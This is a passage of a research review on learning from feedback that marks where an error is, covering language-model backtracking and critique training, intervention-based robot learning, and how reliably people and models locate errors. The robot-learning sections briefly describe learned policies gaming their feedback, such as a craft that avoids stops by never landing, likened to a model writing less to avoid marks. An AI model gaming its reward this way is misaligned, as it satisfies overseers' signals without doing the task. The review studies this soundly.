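1. PaLM 2 writes a solution, always choosing the most likely next token.
2. A program cuts the solution off just before the first mistake.
3. PaLM 2 rewrites the faulty step with some randomness, up to eight times, until it produces something different.
4. PaLM 2 completes the solution from the new step, again choosing the most likely tokens.

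No message tells the model that it went wrong, and nothing steers it towards the right step.

The table compares cutting at the true mistake with cutting at a random position. It gives the percentage of wrong answers that became right and of right answers that became wrong.

| Task | Wrong answers repaired: true position | Wrong answers repaired: random position | Right answers lost: true position | Right answers lost: random position |
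|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

When the model was given the true position of the mistake, it repaired between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many wrong answers as when the position was chosen at random. The advantage was largest in the brackets task, where solutions averaged 24.5 steps and a random choice seldom landed on the mistake. Even with the true position, the model repaired only 18% to 44% of wrong answers, depending on the task. Tyen and colleagues call the models' ability to correct mistakes robust, which is too strong a word for these rates, though the model had only one new attempt at each solution.

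Some right answers were lost because rewriting a mistake can change a final answer that happened to be correct. Each task had fewer than 90 right answers, so these percentages represent only a few solutions. The losses matter most for a model that is already accurate. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, on the shuffled objects task, backtracking would raise a model's accuracy to 68.6% if it started at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% if it started at 99%.

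They also simulated unreliable markers by replacing some of the true error positions with wrong ones. For most tasks, backtracking fixed more answers than it spoiled once 60% to 70% of the marks were accurate. The models of the time were less accurate than that. GPT-4 found the right position in at most 53% of solutions, and a small classifier trained on every task except the one being tested found it in 6% to 38%.

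### Problems the model could not solve

*InT* applied a similar test to 334 olympiad-level mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, had failed in all 128 attempts. The model then compared a failed attempt with a reference solution, identified the first error, and wrote one step to replace it. The researchers discarded any replacement that gave away the final answer.

| What the model continued from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
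|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| Steps before the error | 0.073% | 31 |
| Steps before the error, plus the error | 0.071% | 29 |
| Steps before the error, plus a correction | 1.56% | 80 |
| The same, with a larger model writing the correction | 2.87% | 101 |
| The same, with the small model correcting without a reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |

Resuming just before the error was no better than starting again, and hardly better than leaving the error in. Inaccurate locations can't fully explain this, because a correction at the same place made success about 20 times as likely.

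The correction needed the reference solution to be effective. Without the solution, the success rate was 0.17%, about a ninth of the rate with it. Some of that drop may be due to the model locating the error less accurately, since it also had to find the error unaided. But most of the correction's value seems to have come from the reference solution, which the model could not have written itself.

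A replacement step may also suggest an approach to the rest of the problem, in addition to repairing the error. The replacements were typically under 200 tokens, in attempts that averaged nearly 7,000, but that is long enough to include such a hint.

The two columns of results aren't fully consistent. With the 32 attempts per problem that the paper describes, solving 31 of the 334 problems would require a success rate of at least 0.29%, but the listed rate is 0.073%. Both columns rank the six conditions in the same order, so the comparison between conditions probably holds.

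### Training on one-step corrections

*InT* then trained the model on such corrections. From about 4,000 hard problems, it kept the 1,076 for which at least one of 32 continuations from the correction reached the right answer. The model first learned by imitation to write the correct prefix followed by the correction. It was then trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with feedback on whether its final answers were right.

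The choice of text to imitate made a large difference. In a trial on 235 problems, the model solved 202 at least once after imitating the prefix and the correction. It solved 162 after imitating the correction without the prefix, and only 111 after imitating the prefix, the correction and the rest of a successful solution. The researchers think that imitating the whole solution makes the model less likely to explore other ways to finish.

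The next table shows results on new problems. The right-hand column is an average over four test sets. In two of them, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 16.9 | 29.9 |
| Reference solutions, then reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 21.2 |
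| Model's own rewritten solutions, then reinforcement learning | 15.5 | 28.7 |
| One-step corrections, then reinforcement learning | 25.6 | 34.9 |

Excluding the training problems, the model trained on corrections scored 3.0 points higher on average than the one trained only on verdicts. The paper reports a lead of 5.5 points because its average includes the training problems, where the models scored 28.8 and 13.5. The abstract also highlights a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, but verdicts alone produced almost 12 of those points, and the test used only 40 problems.

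A model trained to imitate reference solutions performed worse than the untrained model, even though these solutions contain far more correct material than a one-step correction. The solutions were unlike anything the model would write itself, and imitating them made its choice of tokens more random. A one-step correction keeps most of the text in the model's own words, which may be why it worked better.

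No model in this comparison learned from locations alone. The closest evidence is VPPO's small advantage over GRPO, which was measured with different models and tests.

### When a location is enough

The puzzle and olympiad results are compatible if knowing where an error is helps only when the learner already gives the right step a reasonable probability. In the puzzles, most steps have few plausible alternatives. If two words are in the wrong order, the other order is probably right. The olympiad problems were ones the model almost never solved.

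If a continuation succeeds only when it begins with a step as good as the correction, the *InT* figures imply that the model wrote such a step by itself in roughly 5% of its continuations (0.073/1.56). That is low, but the larger difficulty was that more than 98% of continuations failed even with the corrected step in place, so the model must usually have gone wrong again later. In theory, a learner benefits most from error locations when it receives a new one after every failure, but neither experiment tested this.

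The two experiments also differ in their models, markers and methods of choosing a new step, so they can't establish the explanation on their own. The prefix test by Liu and colleagues looks like a counterexample, because their model solved eight competition problems when it continued from its own correct prefixes, after failing to solve them from the start. The reverse happened on only one problem, which the model solved from the start but never from a prefix.

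But the prefixes allowed far more attempts, up to 1,024. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail 32 times in a row 72% of the time, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024 further attempts. The eight problems therefore don't show that returning to a prefix works better than starting again, and *InT* found no such advantage on harder problems.

An automatic process reward model marked the errors in that test. It chose the same step as GPT-o1 in 60% of 300 sampled solutions and an earlier step in another 25%. An early mark does little harm here because the shorter prefix it leaves is still correct. The unequal number of attempts is therefore a more serious weakness than the inaccuracy of the marks.

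Other studies give the model the error's location in a message instead of cutting the solution off. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini corrected 16.9% of its wrong solutions when told only that they were wrong, and 19.9% when an automatic detector also highlighted suspicious words. Highlighting the true errors would have raised the rate only to about 20.3%, little more than three percentage points above the rate without highlighting, so the main obstacle for this model was finding the right replacement.

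*Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) found a clearer benefit on questions that require several facts. Models corrected more answers when they saw a confidence score for each step in addition to the verdict. Stronger reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 improved the most, which would be expected if knowing where an error is helps a model that can supply the missing step.

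In contrast, *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that hints about where an error was made all three of its models worse at correcting their errors in grade-school mathematics. Without hints, the strongest model corrected 17% of its errors, the smallest share of the three. The paper suggests that strong models avoid the easy errors, so the ones they do make are deeper. If so, a model's success at correcting an error depends on how hard that error is for that model, rather than on the model's overall strength. The negative effect of hints is harder to interpret, because a model generated the locations and some may have been wrong.

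A model may also fail to act on an accurate mark even when the repair is easy. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a detector flagged steps in grade-school problems that seemed to contain a miscalculation, and the model then received a message asking it to reconsider. Even with the most effective message, the model corrected only 11.8% of the flagged errors. It could repeat its first answer, whereas backtracking forced PaLM 2 to write something else.

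*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) also cuts the solution off instead of sending a message. The model writes its reasoning as separate thoughts, locates its own error, and resumes from the last correct thought. When it was always told correctly whether its answer was right, it improved by 20% to 40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. This is another sign that resuming from the right place can work, but a model that can retry until its answer is confirmed correct would improve even if it located its errors poorly.

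At the other extreme, a strong enough model can fix most errors without any help. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) inserted errors into good answers and asked models to improve them. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with simulated user feedback. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it.

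### Feedback that explains the error

Programming tools automatically give feedback that both locates and explains an error. When a Python program crashes, the interpreter reports the line and the type of error, such as a NameError if the program uses a variable it never defined.

*LETI* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) trained two small models on an interpreter's error reports, without needing correct programs written by people. A model wrote 128 programs for each of 374 simple exercises, and the interpreter ran them against tests. The model then learned to predict each program from the exercise, a label for "good" or "bad", and any error report. After training, the researchers put the "good" label in front of new exercises.

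The larger model, with 2 billion parameters, initially solved 4.5% of new exercises. This rose to 28.0% with error reports and 18.5% with labels alone. The smaller model, with 350 million parameters, went from 7.4% to 14.0% with reports and 10.8% with labels alone. But when the researchers cut the training exercises to 128, the smaller model improved more slowly with reports than without. Wang and colleagues suggest it may have been too small to learn from the text.

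Much of the larger model's improvement came from no longer adding irrelevant text after its programs. That text had caused syntax errors, but a simple clean-up rule also removes it. With the rule applied, training with error reports raised the success rate only from 26.9% to 29.5%.

With the error reports, the model learned to avoid mistakes that have an obvious repair. Among 8,000 test programs, NameErrors fell from 810 to 94, but only 149 more programs passed. AssertionErrors, which here mean that a program ran but gave the wrong result, rose by 541, so many of the repaired programs probably still did the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues point out that the report for an AssertionError adds nothing to a pass/fail verdict.

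Recent work uses critiques written by language models. In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of feedback. They asked a 7-billion-parameter model to revise its answers to the 29% of training questions it still failed after reinforcement learning, giving it a written verdict, a verdict with the right final answer, or a critique of every step. They also trained two models with each kind of feedback, on both first attempts and revisions. The table gives the trained models' average scores over eight test sets.

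| Feedback | Failed questions repaired | 7B model after training | 8B model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, no revision | not applicable | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Written verdict | 7.1% | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Verdict and right final answer | 6.9% | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Critique of every step | 55.4% | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Giving the model the correct final answer didn't help it repair its reasoning, but giving it a critique helped a lot. The differences after training were much smaller. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training with critiques raised the average score by 1.8 points over training with the verdict and the final answer, and about 70% of that gain came from three questions in a 30-question competition.

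The critiques combined several kinds of help, since a critique that works through every step locates the error, explains it, and may well include the right calculation. The experiment had no condition that gave only the location, so it can't separate these effects. Another result suggests the critic didn't need to be much more capable than the learner. When the 8-billion-parameter model critiqued its own attempts, it averaged 68.1 after training, almost the same as with critiques from GPT-4o.

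Verbal feedback isn't necessarily better than numerical scores. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, trained a model to produce the answer that had received a given comment, then asked it for answers that would receive praise. It averaged 38.7% on mathematics tests, compared with 38.4% for GRPO trained on numerical scores. GPT-5-nano supplied both the comments and the scores. Comments in the style of a professional reviewer led to results 2.5 points better than casual, user-style ones. Most of the published examples in either style are general judgments, such as "incoherent" or "easy to follow", and don't locate an error, so the study provides little evidence about marks.

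Models can also misuse a critic's feedback. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models struggled to make full use of feedback, whether it was a bare verdict or an explanation by a stronger model that had seen the right answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on critiques may instead learn to follow them even when the critiques are wrong. Feedback that only locates errors can't recommend a wrong repair, though it can mark the wrong place.

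### Separating the location from the explanation

Yu and Gorlla (2026), in *How Much Does the Hint Matter?*, came closest to testing how much an explanation adds to feedback that locates an error. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, on financial problems whose main difficulty is choosing the right accounting convention. In one problem, the model subtracted losses due to empty apartments from a building's total income, when it should have subtracted them only from the rent.

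After a failed attempt, the model received the right final answer, quoted the first faulty clause, and wrote a hint on what to do instead. A program cut the attempt off just before that clause. The model then wrote the next 100 tokens without the hint, and it learned to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself, which had the hint, gave to each possible token. The copy therefore supplied the better continuation, and the hint only helped it do so.

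For comparison, Yu and Gorlla replaced every hint with the sentence "Your mistake is conceptual". The copy still received the location of the error in the original attempt, but no information about how the attempt had gone wrong. On 238 hard test problems, accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points with the uninformative sentence and by 3.0 with the real hints. Hints from a model six times as large worked no better than the model's own. Training on full reference solutions gave 70.4% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for the real hints.

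Three percentage points represent only about seven problems, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from the explanation. It also doesn't prove that the location was responsible, because any warning of an error might have made the copy more careful. And the model needed the right answer to find the location.

The difference between Yu and Gorlla's results and those of *InT* still fits the explanation based on the learner's ability. In Yu and Gorlla's study, GPT-OSS-20B already solved about 69% of the financial test problems before this training, and a choice between accounting conventions usually has few options. A copy of the model that knew where the mistake was could therefore often work out the correction. The olympiad problems in *InT* didn't have such a short list of options, and the model needed someone else's solution to write a useful correction.

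## Stop signals in robot learning

Someone watching a robot arm miss a hole with a peg can see that it is failing, even if they would do no better at the controls. Pressing a stop button marks when the robot's behavior became unacceptable, but not what it should have done. In many set-ups, the person then steers the robot for a few seconds, which adds a correction. Because the stop and the steering are recorded separately, researchers can train a robot on either or both. In simulation, they can also model a supervisor who judges well when to stop the robot but steers it poorly, a combination that is hard to arrange with people.

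### Copying the supervisor or avoiding the stop

The simplest way for a robot to learn from a person is to imitate demonstrations. Small errors then lead it into situations that the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger ones. A method called DAgger reduces this problem by having an expert provide the right action in situations that the robot itself has reached. In a variant, HG-DAgger, the expert takes over whenever they choose, and the robot imitates what they do. Both methods treat the expert's actions as correct, so the robot also learns the expert's mistakes.

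Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, used the decision to intervene instead. They give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, when it should learn to stay out of such situations. Their method works as follows:

1. The robot acts while a supervisor watches.
2. When the supervisor intervenes, a program gives the robot's previous step a reward of −1. All other steps get 0.
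3. The supervisor may steer for a few steps before handing back control.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains on all the recorded steps, including the supervisor's, and the cycle repeats.

The algorithm estimates the total future reward that follows each action, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of −1 for a stop, an action that leads to a stop ten steps later is worth about −0.90, while one that leads to no stop is worth 0. The robot can therefore learn to avoid an early mistake even though the penalty comes later.

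The robot never receives a reward for the task itself. Besides the stops, it gets the supervisor's steering as training data, and in the simulated tests it started with 10 to 50 expert demonstrations.

### Supervisors who judge better than they act

Each simulated supervisor had one policy for steering and a separate value function for judging the robot. The supervisor intervened with about 95% probability when the value function scored the supervisor's action clearly higher than the robot's, and with about 5% probability otherwise. The table shows results with the strongest and weakest supervisors. Scores for the pen task are success rates, and a score of 100 on the other two tasks matches a reference expert.

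| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random stops | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| Walking on two legs | 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 | 57.9 |
| Walking on two legs | 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Hopping on one leg | 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |
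| Hopping on one leg | 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 | 19.5 |

With RLIF, a supervisor that could barely walk trained a robot that walked as well as the reference expert. The timing of the stops was essential for walking, since random stops gave a score of only 19. Timing mattered less for hopping, where random stops still gave 75. This may be because the demonstrations contained no penalties, so even random stops made the robot's own actions look worse than the expert's.

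The supervisor walked poorly, but its judgment was excellent. When Luo and colleagues replaced its value function with one trained on data from a policy that scored about 10, the robot's score fell from 103 to 34, which was still above the supervisor's own score of 20. Most of the robot's gain over the supervisor had therefore depended on good judgment.

Their theorem makes this condition explicit. Let V* be the expected total reward of the best possible policy, V_act that of the supervisor's steering, and V_judge that of the policy behind the supervisor's judgments. RLIF's shortfall from V* is then at most

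min(V* − V_judge, V* − V_act) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here δ is how much worse the robot's action must be before the supervisor is likely to intervene, and ε reflects how often the robot's choices differ from those of the two policies. The bound for DAgger has V* − V_act in place of the minimum. Suppose the best policy earns 100, the policy behind the supervisor's judgments earns 95, and the supervisor's steering earns 40. If δ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 2, so the theorem guarantees 93 for RLIF and 38 for DAgger. The robot is sure to surpass its supervisor when V_judge exceeds V_act by more than the last term. The theorem assumes that people can judge better than they act and provides no evidence for that assumption.

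Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with a person supervising a real robot arm. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, the arm inserted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in all 20 trials. After seven rounds of training to unfold a cloth, it succeeded in 19 of 20. Besides the stops, the robot had five imperfect demonstrations to start with and learned from the person's steering.

### Avoiding stops without doing the task

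Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, gave the supervisor only an emergency stop, which ended the attempt, and no way to steer. In a simulated landing task, the supervisor stopped the craft for descending too fast near the ground. A craft trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground and never landed.

How much a robot can learn from stops depends on how strict the supervisor is. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all stops. If the supervisor stops only one dangerous action, a huge number of policies avoid stops, including useless ones.

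The remedy, called RIFT, starts from a policy π₀ that already has some idea of the task, for instance from imitation. Training then maximizes the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ × (−φₜ − ω × KL(π ‖ π₀))

where φₜ is the probability of a stop at step t, KL measures how far the new policy π departs from π₀, and ω sets the weight of that departure. With a small ω, the robot mainly avoids stops, and among the ways of doing so it favors those closest to its earlier behavior. As with marks on text, the replacement comes from what the learner already tends to do. RIFT improved the robot across a range of stopping rules, whereas RLIF did well only when the stops were highly informative.

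### What it means when nobody intervenes

A supervisor who lets the robot continue also provides information. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, modeled the probability that a person steps in as

Φ(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of intervening. If the person's action would be better by 2 and c is 1, they step in 84% of the time. If c is 3, they do so only 16% of the time. Silence is therefore good evidence that the robot's action was acceptable when intervening is easy, and weak evidence when it is hard.

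MILE trains the robot's policy to fit when the person did and did not intervene, and to imitate the person's steering. In four simulated tasks with little data, it matched or outperformed every other method tested, including RLIF and HG-DAgger. But the simulated supervisors used MILE's formula to decide when to intervene, which gave MILE an advantage.

The evidence from people is more convincing, though limited. When a person supervised a real robot arm, MILE succeeded 80% of the time at fitting a block through a hole after four rounds of three attempts each, while the imitation methods hardly improved. In a study with ten participants, the model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained only to classify them. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model considers only the current situation, although people often wait to see whether a robot will recover.

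### When people really step in

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people with experience of controlling robots as they supervised simulated arms on three tasks. People stepped in after the robot had stalled or lost progress, but its latest action before an intervention was about as good as at other times. This contradicts the assumption behind RLIF's simulated supervisors, which react to a single bad action.

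A model based on recent progress predicted 61% of the interventions in new data, compared with 45% for a model based on the latest action. But only 17.5% of the interventions the progress-based model predicted took place, so it is still hard to predict when a person will intervene.

The participants steered poorly. By a well-trained policy's estimate, their actions took about three times as many steps to reach the goal as the best actions would have, and 30% of their takeovers moved the robot further from the goal. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. These results support the premise that people can notice a problem without being able to fix it well.

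Q-OIL, a method from Teegavarapu and colleagues, still learns from the person's steering. It gives the robot a reward for completing the task and a small bonus for actions like those the person took. The bonus makes the robot try such actions more often, and its influence fades as interventions become rarer. Q-OIL also includes some direct imitation.

When four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, Q-OIL did best and RLIF failed to learn within 8,000 to 12,000 steps. Short training can't fully explain the failure, because RLIF had learned peg insertion in 20 minutes, which is at most 12,000 steps at ten per second. The tasks and supervisors also differed between the two experiments. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL needed 17 takeovers during training and then put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts. A similar method without the bonus needed 36 takeovers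 and never succeeded. With real supervisors, then, imperfect corrections were more useful than the stops alone.

### Marks that come too late

A person can react only after a mistake, so a stop usually comes at a later step than the mistake itself. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, describe other causes of delay: supervisors get distracted, small errors become visible only once they add up, and people who trust a robot give it time to recover. If a driver takes over just before the car hits a tree, the takeover shows the car how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the road. In their simulations, robots learned less from late takeovers than from prompt ones.

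RLIF's value estimates assign some of the blame for a stop to earlier steps, but the method needs enough attempts to distinguish the mistake from the harmless steps after it. An earlier method by Spencer and colleagues treated every situation in a short window before the stop as bad. A longer delay between the mistake and the stop requires a longer window, which includes more harmless steps.

Zhu and colleagues therefore train a model to estimate a cost for each step. The model learns costs that add up to more in windows that ended in a stop than in windows that did not. Harmless steps keep a low cost because they also appear in windows without a stop. After each intervention, the supervisor says roughly how much error they had tolerated. The method compares a stop only with uninterrupted windows in which the supervisor was at least as strict, since a lax supervisor may have let worse mistakes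 pass. The robot then learns to avoid costly steps everywhere and to imitate the supervisor's steering where it is available. This reduced crashes in simulated driving, but the robot learned from corrections and estimates of the delay as well as from the stops.

Spreading a signal back to earlier steps can also do harm. If the bonus in Q-OIL reached the steps before a takeover, the robot would learn to get into trouble so that someone would step in. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by judging what comes next with a second value estimate that leaves out the bonus. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) deals with a similar problem when a person rescues an attempt that then succeeds. It credits the result only to the robot's own steps after the last takeover, so the mistakes that led to the rescue get no credit.

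The estimates can also make supervision easier. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, trained a model to predict where a person would intervene and spread its predictions back to earlier steps. The robot could then ask for help before making the mistake, and the person no longer had to watch constantly.

### Marks that are wrong

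*Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) measured the effect of random errors in feedback. A simulated teacher judged every action of a simulated robot right or wrong, and a set share of the judgments were false. The table shows how many steps the robot needed to learn each task in 99% of training sessions.

| False judgments | Sorting objects | Finding a way through a maze |
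|---|---|---|
| None | 503 | 393 |
| 10% | 892 | 871 |
| 30% | 4,065 | 5,681 |
| 50% | never learned | never learned |

At a 50% error rate, "right" and "wrong" are equally likely whatever the robot does, so the feedback carries no information. A judgment that carries up to one bit when always accurate carries at most 0.53 bits with 10% errors and 0.12 bits with 30%. If learning time depended only on information, it would be about 1.9 times as long with 10% errors and 8.4 times as long with 30% as with error-free feedback. The measured increases for sorting were close to this, at 1.8 and 8.1 times. Errors slowed learning more in the maze than in sorting.

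The limit of one half applies to a signal with two equally informative values. A mark that picks out one step in a hundred can be wrong more than half the time and still narrow the search, as happened with the agents that learned from often inaccurate diagnoses of their own errors. Late stops are a different problem from random errors because collecting more stops won't correct a consistent delay. If every stop comes a second late, the training method has to allow for it.

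### From robots to text

A person can often judge a robot's attempt faster than a piece of text, and spot its errors more easily. Each attempt at inserting the peg lasted at most five seconds, and the supervisor could judge it by watching. A language model can also try again easily, for instance by resetting to an earlier step, but a person has to read each new attempt. A supervisor can see that a car has left the road, whereas a line of a proof with a dropped minus sign looks much like a correct one.

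Reaction time matters less in text because a reader can go back and mark an earlier line, though they may still mark a symptom instead of its cause. Silence is harder to interpret in text, because a reader who marks nothing in a long proof may not have followed it, while a supervisor who lets a robot continue has probably seen what it did.

The craft that never lands is like a language model that avoids marks by writing less. RIFT's remedy is easy to apply to language models, because their reinforcement learning often already includes a penalty for departing from the original model. But that penalty helps only if the original model tends to attempt the task in a useful way.

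## How reliably people and models find errors

A model can learn from marks only if the marker finds real errors. A marker can miss an error, notice an error but mark the wrong place, or mark something that is correct. A single percentage rarely shows which of these mistakes occurred.

The models that Recchia and colleagues tested rejected correct solutions, detected flaws without locating them, and missed flaws entirely. For one part of *FindTheFlaws*, experts wrote flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions, with errors meant to fool a non-expert who had internet access. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 96% of these flawed solutions but also 62% of the correct ones. GPT-4o noticed that something was wrong in 75% of the flawed solutions but identified the first error in only 41%. On medical questions, Llama 3.3 70B accepted every correct answer but missed the errors in 76% of the flawed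 ones.

False alarms do the most damage in long work, because most of its steps are sound. Suppose one step in a hundred is wrong, and a marker flags a wrong step 90% of the time and a sound one 5% of the time. The marker then makes about five false marks for each real error, so only about 15% of the marks are correct. A marker who stops at the first suspicious step does even worse. If the error is at step 50, the chance of reaching it without a false alarm is 0.95⁴⁹, or about 8%.

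### Why agreement is not accuracy

Studies of human markers often report how well the markers agree, since there may be no better authority to check a marker against than another expert. When two markers disagree about a step, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree and both be wrong.

Some agreement is also due to chance. Two people who each flag 5% of steps at random will agree on about 90% of the steps, because both leave most steps unflagged. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, and so does Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two annotators. Neither corrects for mistakes that the annotators share.

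Experts who check a model's answers can often be wrong about the correct answer themselves. Recchia and colleagues had two clinicians answer each of 319 medical exam questions and evaluate an answer that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 got 80% of the questions wrong. The clinicians could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, but they chose the official answer only about half the time.

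On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. The published agreement rates imply that the two chose the same answer on about 81% of these questions, where they were most likely to be wrong, compared with 52% of the rest.

Some of the official answers may be wrong, or may follow American practice where the clinicians followed British practice. Another possible reason is that both clinicians had read the same argument for a wrong answer. Partway through, Recchia and colleagues warned the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. The clinician who had worked on all the questions then sided with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%, and chose the official answer 58% of the time, up from 46%. The warning made no clear difference to the other clinicians.

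Experts in mathematics also sometimes agree on a wrong judgment. When Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, the experts agreed that every step was right in a few solutions whose final answer was wrong. These solutions made up less than 1% of the total, and most were for olympiad-level problems.

### What experts find and miss

The table shows how well experts did on several parts of *FindTheFlaws*, measured against other experts' judgments or an answer key. A single expert made each judgment, except in surgery, where the figures reflect the majority view of three clinicians. For the last column, a language model decided whether two descriptions named the same flaw.

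| Material | Flawed items noticed (%) | Sound items accepted (%) | Same flaw identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs | 97.8 | 99.1 | not measured |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 91.6 | 93.4 | 59.6 |
| Sentences about Lojban grammar | 86.7 | 98.8 | 86.7 |
| Sentences about surgery | 89.7 | 91.5 | 84.6 |
| Sentences about law | 81.6 | 96.4 | 58.7 |
| Answers to medical exam questions | 44.4 | 91.9 | 34.4 |

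In every row, experts were more likely to miss a flaw than to reject sound work. The figures for single sentences overstate how accurate experts are, because Recchia and colleagues left out the 16% to 20% of sentences on which the original reviewers disagreed.

Agreement is highest when a marker can check each item against a clear rule. Two programmers agreed 96.6% of the time (kappa 0.93) on whether a program solved its problem. To mark a program wrong, they had to give a test case it would fail. Non-experts marking simple puzzles also agreed almost perfectly. But a rule helps only if everyone accepts it. Lojban is an artificial language with a formal grammar, yet one expert objected to 18 of the 48 questions about it because speakers dispute whether breaking a certain rule makes a sentence ungrammatical.

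Agreement is lower when the conclusion is sound but the reasoning is faulty. Recchia and colleagues collected arguments that were right about whether a program worked but contained some other flaw. In most cases only one of the two programmers noticed a flaw, and their descriptions matched 26% of the time.

Omissions are also hard to find because the marker has to notice something that isn't there. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof by cases that leaves out one of the cases. Each sentence in such a proof can be true. The human experts caught the gap, but an automatic verifier marked the step correct.

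Markers may also disagree because there is more than one way to repair the work. If line 2 of a proof assumes that a number is even and line 6 treats it as odd, changing either line removes the contradiction. There are even more ways to repair style, which may be partly why the translation students agreed so little on how much of a sentence to mark. Even when a language model could compare the flawed solution with the correct one, it chose the same first error as those who introduced the flaw in only 74% of the graduate-level science solutions.

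Two careful markers would also disagree if they followed different rules for labeling the steps after a mistake. Pandit and colleagues count every step that derives from a mistake as wrong. *AudioProcessBench* allows some steps that only restate earlier ones to count as correct. If an early step falsely reports a dog's bark in a recording, a later step that repeats the claim can count as correct, but one that uses it to rule out an answer counts as wrong.

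### Step labels in mathematics

ProcessBench shows that experts find it hard to agree on where an error is, even with doctoral-level training and a reference solution. Three annotators looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer.

The first three experts agreed on 96% of the correct grade-school solutions and 80% of the correct solutions in the hardest set. For flawed solutions, the figures were 67% and 48%. These percentages exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded, nearly all because no three annotators agreed. When those are included, the first three experts agreed on fewer than half of all the solutions. ProcessBench therefore leaves out many of the errors that experts find hardest to locate, and models' scores on it probably overstate how well they would do on unselected solutions.

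None of these studies gave the same work to both experts and laypeople, so we can't tell directly how much expertise adds. The translation studies don't show this either, because their markers were students and professionals rather than crowd workers. Non-experts did best on tasks where they had something to check the work against. The puzzle annotators had the rules, and the crowd workers who checked answers for factual errors had the source passages.

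*LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of locating errors in science and logic, separates steps that contradict the information in the problem from steps that rely on false outside knowledge. This distinction may help to predict where laypeople will struggle. A careful layperson could find a contradiction, but recognizing a false outside claim requires knowledge they may lack.

### Models on ProcessBench and a harder successor

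For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from twelve open models and had one of those models split them all into steps of similar size. A system that marks every solution correct scores zero, because the score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones.

OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench in 2024, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o. It located 89% of the first errors in solutions to grade-school problems and 75% in the hardest set, and it wrongly flagged 2% to 8% of correct solutions, depending on the set. Small models trained for this task have since improved. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 56.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model that Zheng and colleagues had trained on human step labels. The paper's comparison includes no frontier model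 newer than o1-mini, so it doesn't show how well the strongest systems of 2026 would do.

Locating errors in an agent's actions is harder. On a test built from household tasks, online shopping and questions that need research, GPT-4.1 found the earliest error in 28% of failed attempts when simply asked to. Zhang and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model found it in 54%, although it was trained only on mathematics.

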